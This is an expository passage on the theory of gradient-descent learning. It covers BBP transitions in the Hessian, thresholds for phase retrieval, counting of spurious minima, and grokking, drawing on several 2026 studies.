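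Width can also change the type of transition. The overlap of the top eigenvector with the signal grows continuously from zero in a spiked matrix, but in some of the wider networks it jumps from zero to a finite value. The jump occurs when the density of eigenvalues decays exponentially at the edge of the bulk instead of as a square root. At finite N, the eigenvector then becomes informative well below the predicted sample ratio. Annesi and colleagues found a few cases in which extra width slightly raises the predicted ratio, but this finite-size effect tends to offset the increase.

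These results cover only the Hessian at the start, and the direction may later disappear. They therefore do not show that extra width lowers the infinite-N threshold, though it should help gradient descent in practice.

### The minima that stop the descent

The threshold states in these studies come from replica calculations or simulations. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, instead count the minima of the phase retrieval loss with the Kac-Rice formula. Because the loss is not Gaussian, the count first requires optimising over probability distributions. They reduce this to optimising over a few numbers, which a computer can do. The solution also predicts the Hessian's spectrum and the joint distribution of y and ŷ at a typical minimum.

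Their bound on the number of minima requires that the loss not fall along the signal direction. This requirement lets the bound rule out spurious minima above a finite sample ratio α, because without it the count of points with relatively few descending directions stays exponentially large at every finite α.

For each overlap, Maillard and colleagues then calculate when a typical minimum becomes unstable towards the signal. This can happen at sample ratios where the bound still allows exponentially many minima, though it does not prove they exist.

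They compared the predictions with gradient descent in 512 dimensions, holding the overlap at a chosen value for a while before releasing it. At overlaps of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the trapped runs had losses close to that of the most numerous minima. The Hessian eigenvalues and the joint distribution of y and ŷ also closely matched the predictions. Even at zero overlap, the predictions fit the measurements far better than predictions for a random x would. This supports the idea that descent fits the data before it finds the signal.

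Gradient descent started from zero overlap began to succeed close to the sample ratio where the most numerous minima become unstable. Agreement was worse when it started from larger overlaps. Maillard and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of locating the transition in simulations, and possibly to the difference between the average and typical numbers of minima. Their starting formulas are essentially rigorous, but they have not yet proved the simplification.

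### A proved threshold for the Hessian

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove when the descending direction exists. They study a two-layer network that learns from M samples of an N-dimensional Gaussian input, with M/N fixed at α. The labels may depend on several hidden directions of the input. Gradient descent trains only the first layer and uses all the samples at every step.

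Hidden directions can be easy or hard. A direction is hard if knowing the label and the input's components along the easy directions doesn't change the expected value of the component along it. Suppose the label is a generic symmetric function of two components z₁ and z₂. The direction of z₁ + z₂ is then easy, and the direction of z₁ − z₂ is hard, because swapping the components changes the sign of the difference but not the label. In phase retrieval, the only hidden direction is hard.

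Earlier work had shown that, under suitable conditions, networks begin to learn the easy directions within a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang prove that the overlap with the hard directions still tends to zero after any fixed number of steps. They derive a threshold α*(t) for the Hessian after t steps, both for a single neuron and for very wide networks. Above the threshold, the Hessian has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. Below it, none of the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues overlaps with those directions.

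The same data determine both the path and the Hessian, and the proof has to account for this dependence. The studies of phase retrieval used random-matrix formulas that ignore it. Montanari and Wang show that, given the path, the data behave like fresh Gaussian data except in a small number of directions. The dependence therefore changes neither the bulk of the Hessian's spectrum nor the eigenvalues that carry information about the hard directions.

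Evaluating α*(t) requires only the joint distribution of labels and predictions after t steps. Montanari and Wang compute this distribution with equations that play the same role as the CHSCK equations, but for discrete steps and with a complete proof. Their prediction for learning is the limit of α*(t) at large t, which assumes that the predictions converge.

The tests train a single neuron on phase retrieval data. Its activation is either GeLU, a smooth function common in large networks, or a bounded version of the quadratic function. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, keeps the Hessian's weights bounded. The tests cover N = 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 runs at each setting, and a run counts as successful if the overlap exceeds ½. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

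| Loss or neuron | Smallest α with a descending direction at the start | Predicted threshold at long times | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without a denominator | not calculated | 13.8 | about 7, from a random start |
| Loss with c = 1 | 1.13 | 6.55 | 5.5, after holding x on the equator |
| Loss with c = 0.1 | 2.16 | 4.65 | 4.5, after holding x on the equator |
| GeLU neuron | 4.35 | 6.05 | about 6, from a random start |
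| Bounded quadratic neuron | 2.0 | 3.6 | about 3.6, from a random start |

The predictions for the two neurons agree with simulations even from a random start. One reason may be that their initial and final thresholds are closer together than for c = 1, which leaves a smaller range in which an early advantage could matter.

As in the matrix-tensor model, a BBP transition in the Hessian along the descent path determines whether gradient descent succeeds. The simple formula for the threshold no longer applies, because the threshold now depends on how the predictions have adapted to the data. It varies with the loss, the activation and the training settings. When there are several hidden directions, the network may also learn some of them before the Hessian has any effect.

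The link between the Hessian and successful learning remains unproved. The theorems cover a fixed number of steps as N goes to infinity, whereas escape along the new direction takes on the order of log N steps. Montanari and Wang support the link with a heuristic argument and the simulations.

Bonnaire and colleagues also say that replica calculations are qualitatively correct but not exact in general. For c = 1, the approximate replica calculation gives 6.9, while numerical sampling of threshold states gives 6.55. They expect a more refined replica calculation to close this gap.

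### Why gradient descent needs more samples than the best method

For phase retrieval, a spectral method finds a useful overlap with v once α exceeds 0.5. The GeLU neuron needs about twelve times as many samples, and the bounded quadratic neuron about seven times as many. When the GeLU neuron starts from the best spectral estimate, it needs only about a fifth as many samples as before.

Montanari and Wang explain the gap by treating gradient descent as an implicit spectral method. Descending along the lowest eigenvectors of the Hessian resembles computing the lowest eigenvectors of a weighted sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. A good spectral method uses weights chosen to reveal the signal, but in gradient descent the weights result from the loss, the activation and the path taken.

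Suppose, for example, that the activation is quadratic near zero and the neuron starts with tiny weights. The gradient is then negligible, and the Hessian at zero determines how the weights change. With the Huber loss used in the tests, each sample enters this Hessian with a coefficient proportional to −min(y², 1). Gradient descent therefore performs power iteration on a matrix built with these coefficients, and using other functions of y² as coefficients would recover v from fewer samples.

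### Overfitting before learning

The same theory offers an explanation for grokking, in which a network fits its training data first and predicts new data well only much later. Before the network finds the hard directions, gradient descent can reduce the training loss only by fitting chance patterns in the training data. The test loss improves once the network follows the descending direction and learns the signal.

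Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU neuron in 5,000 dimensions with a smaller step size than in the threshold tests. At α = 5, below the threshold, it never learned the signal. At α = 10 it learned after about 300 steps, and at α = 15 after about 100. The delay is longest near the threshold because the descending eigenvalue is still close to the bulk. At α = 50 the neuron learned rapidly, and its training and test losses were nearly equal because it overfits little with so many samples.

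### Larger networks and real data

Most of these simulations train a single neuron, and the inputs are synthetic and unstructured. In further tests by Montanari and Wang, a network with five GeLU neurons began to learn at α ≈ 3.5, compared with about 6 for one neuron. Their theorems cover only one neuron or very wide networks, so they don't predict a threshold for five. Testing the prediction for very wide networks would have taken too much computation. When they increased the width and the dimension together, keeping the width at one per cent of the dimension, the threshold rose slightly. They list intermediate widths and non-Gaussian inputs as open problems.

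Sarao Mannelli and colleagues expect the mechanism to appear in every learning problem where no method beats random guessing when samples are few. They acknowledge that even linear regression beats guessing in most learning problems. The division into easy and hard directions partly addresses this limitation, because the Hessian can still determine whether a network learns the hard directions after it has learned the easy ones.

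Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, provide evidence from real data, but for a different matrix. They follow the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, where W is a matrix of network weights, instead of those of the Hessian. In their solvable example, a linear network learns a teacher matrix W* of rank one, and each step with step size ε changes W to

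(1 − ε)W + εW*.

The random initial part of W shrinks while the teacher's part grows, until a BBP transition separates one eigenvalue from the bulk. For a square matrix with entries of initial variance 1/N and ε = 0.1, their formula predicts the transition at the seventh step, when the random part has shrunk to less than half its initial size.

Park and colleagues report that deep networks trained on real data sets show the same pattern of isolated eigenvalues aligned with what the network is learning. This shows that BBP transitions during training also occur outside synthetic data. The result supports the Hessian mechanism only indirectly, because isolated eigenvalues in the weights do not show how gradient descent avoided bad minima. The linear example cannot show this either, because its loss is convex and has no bad minima.
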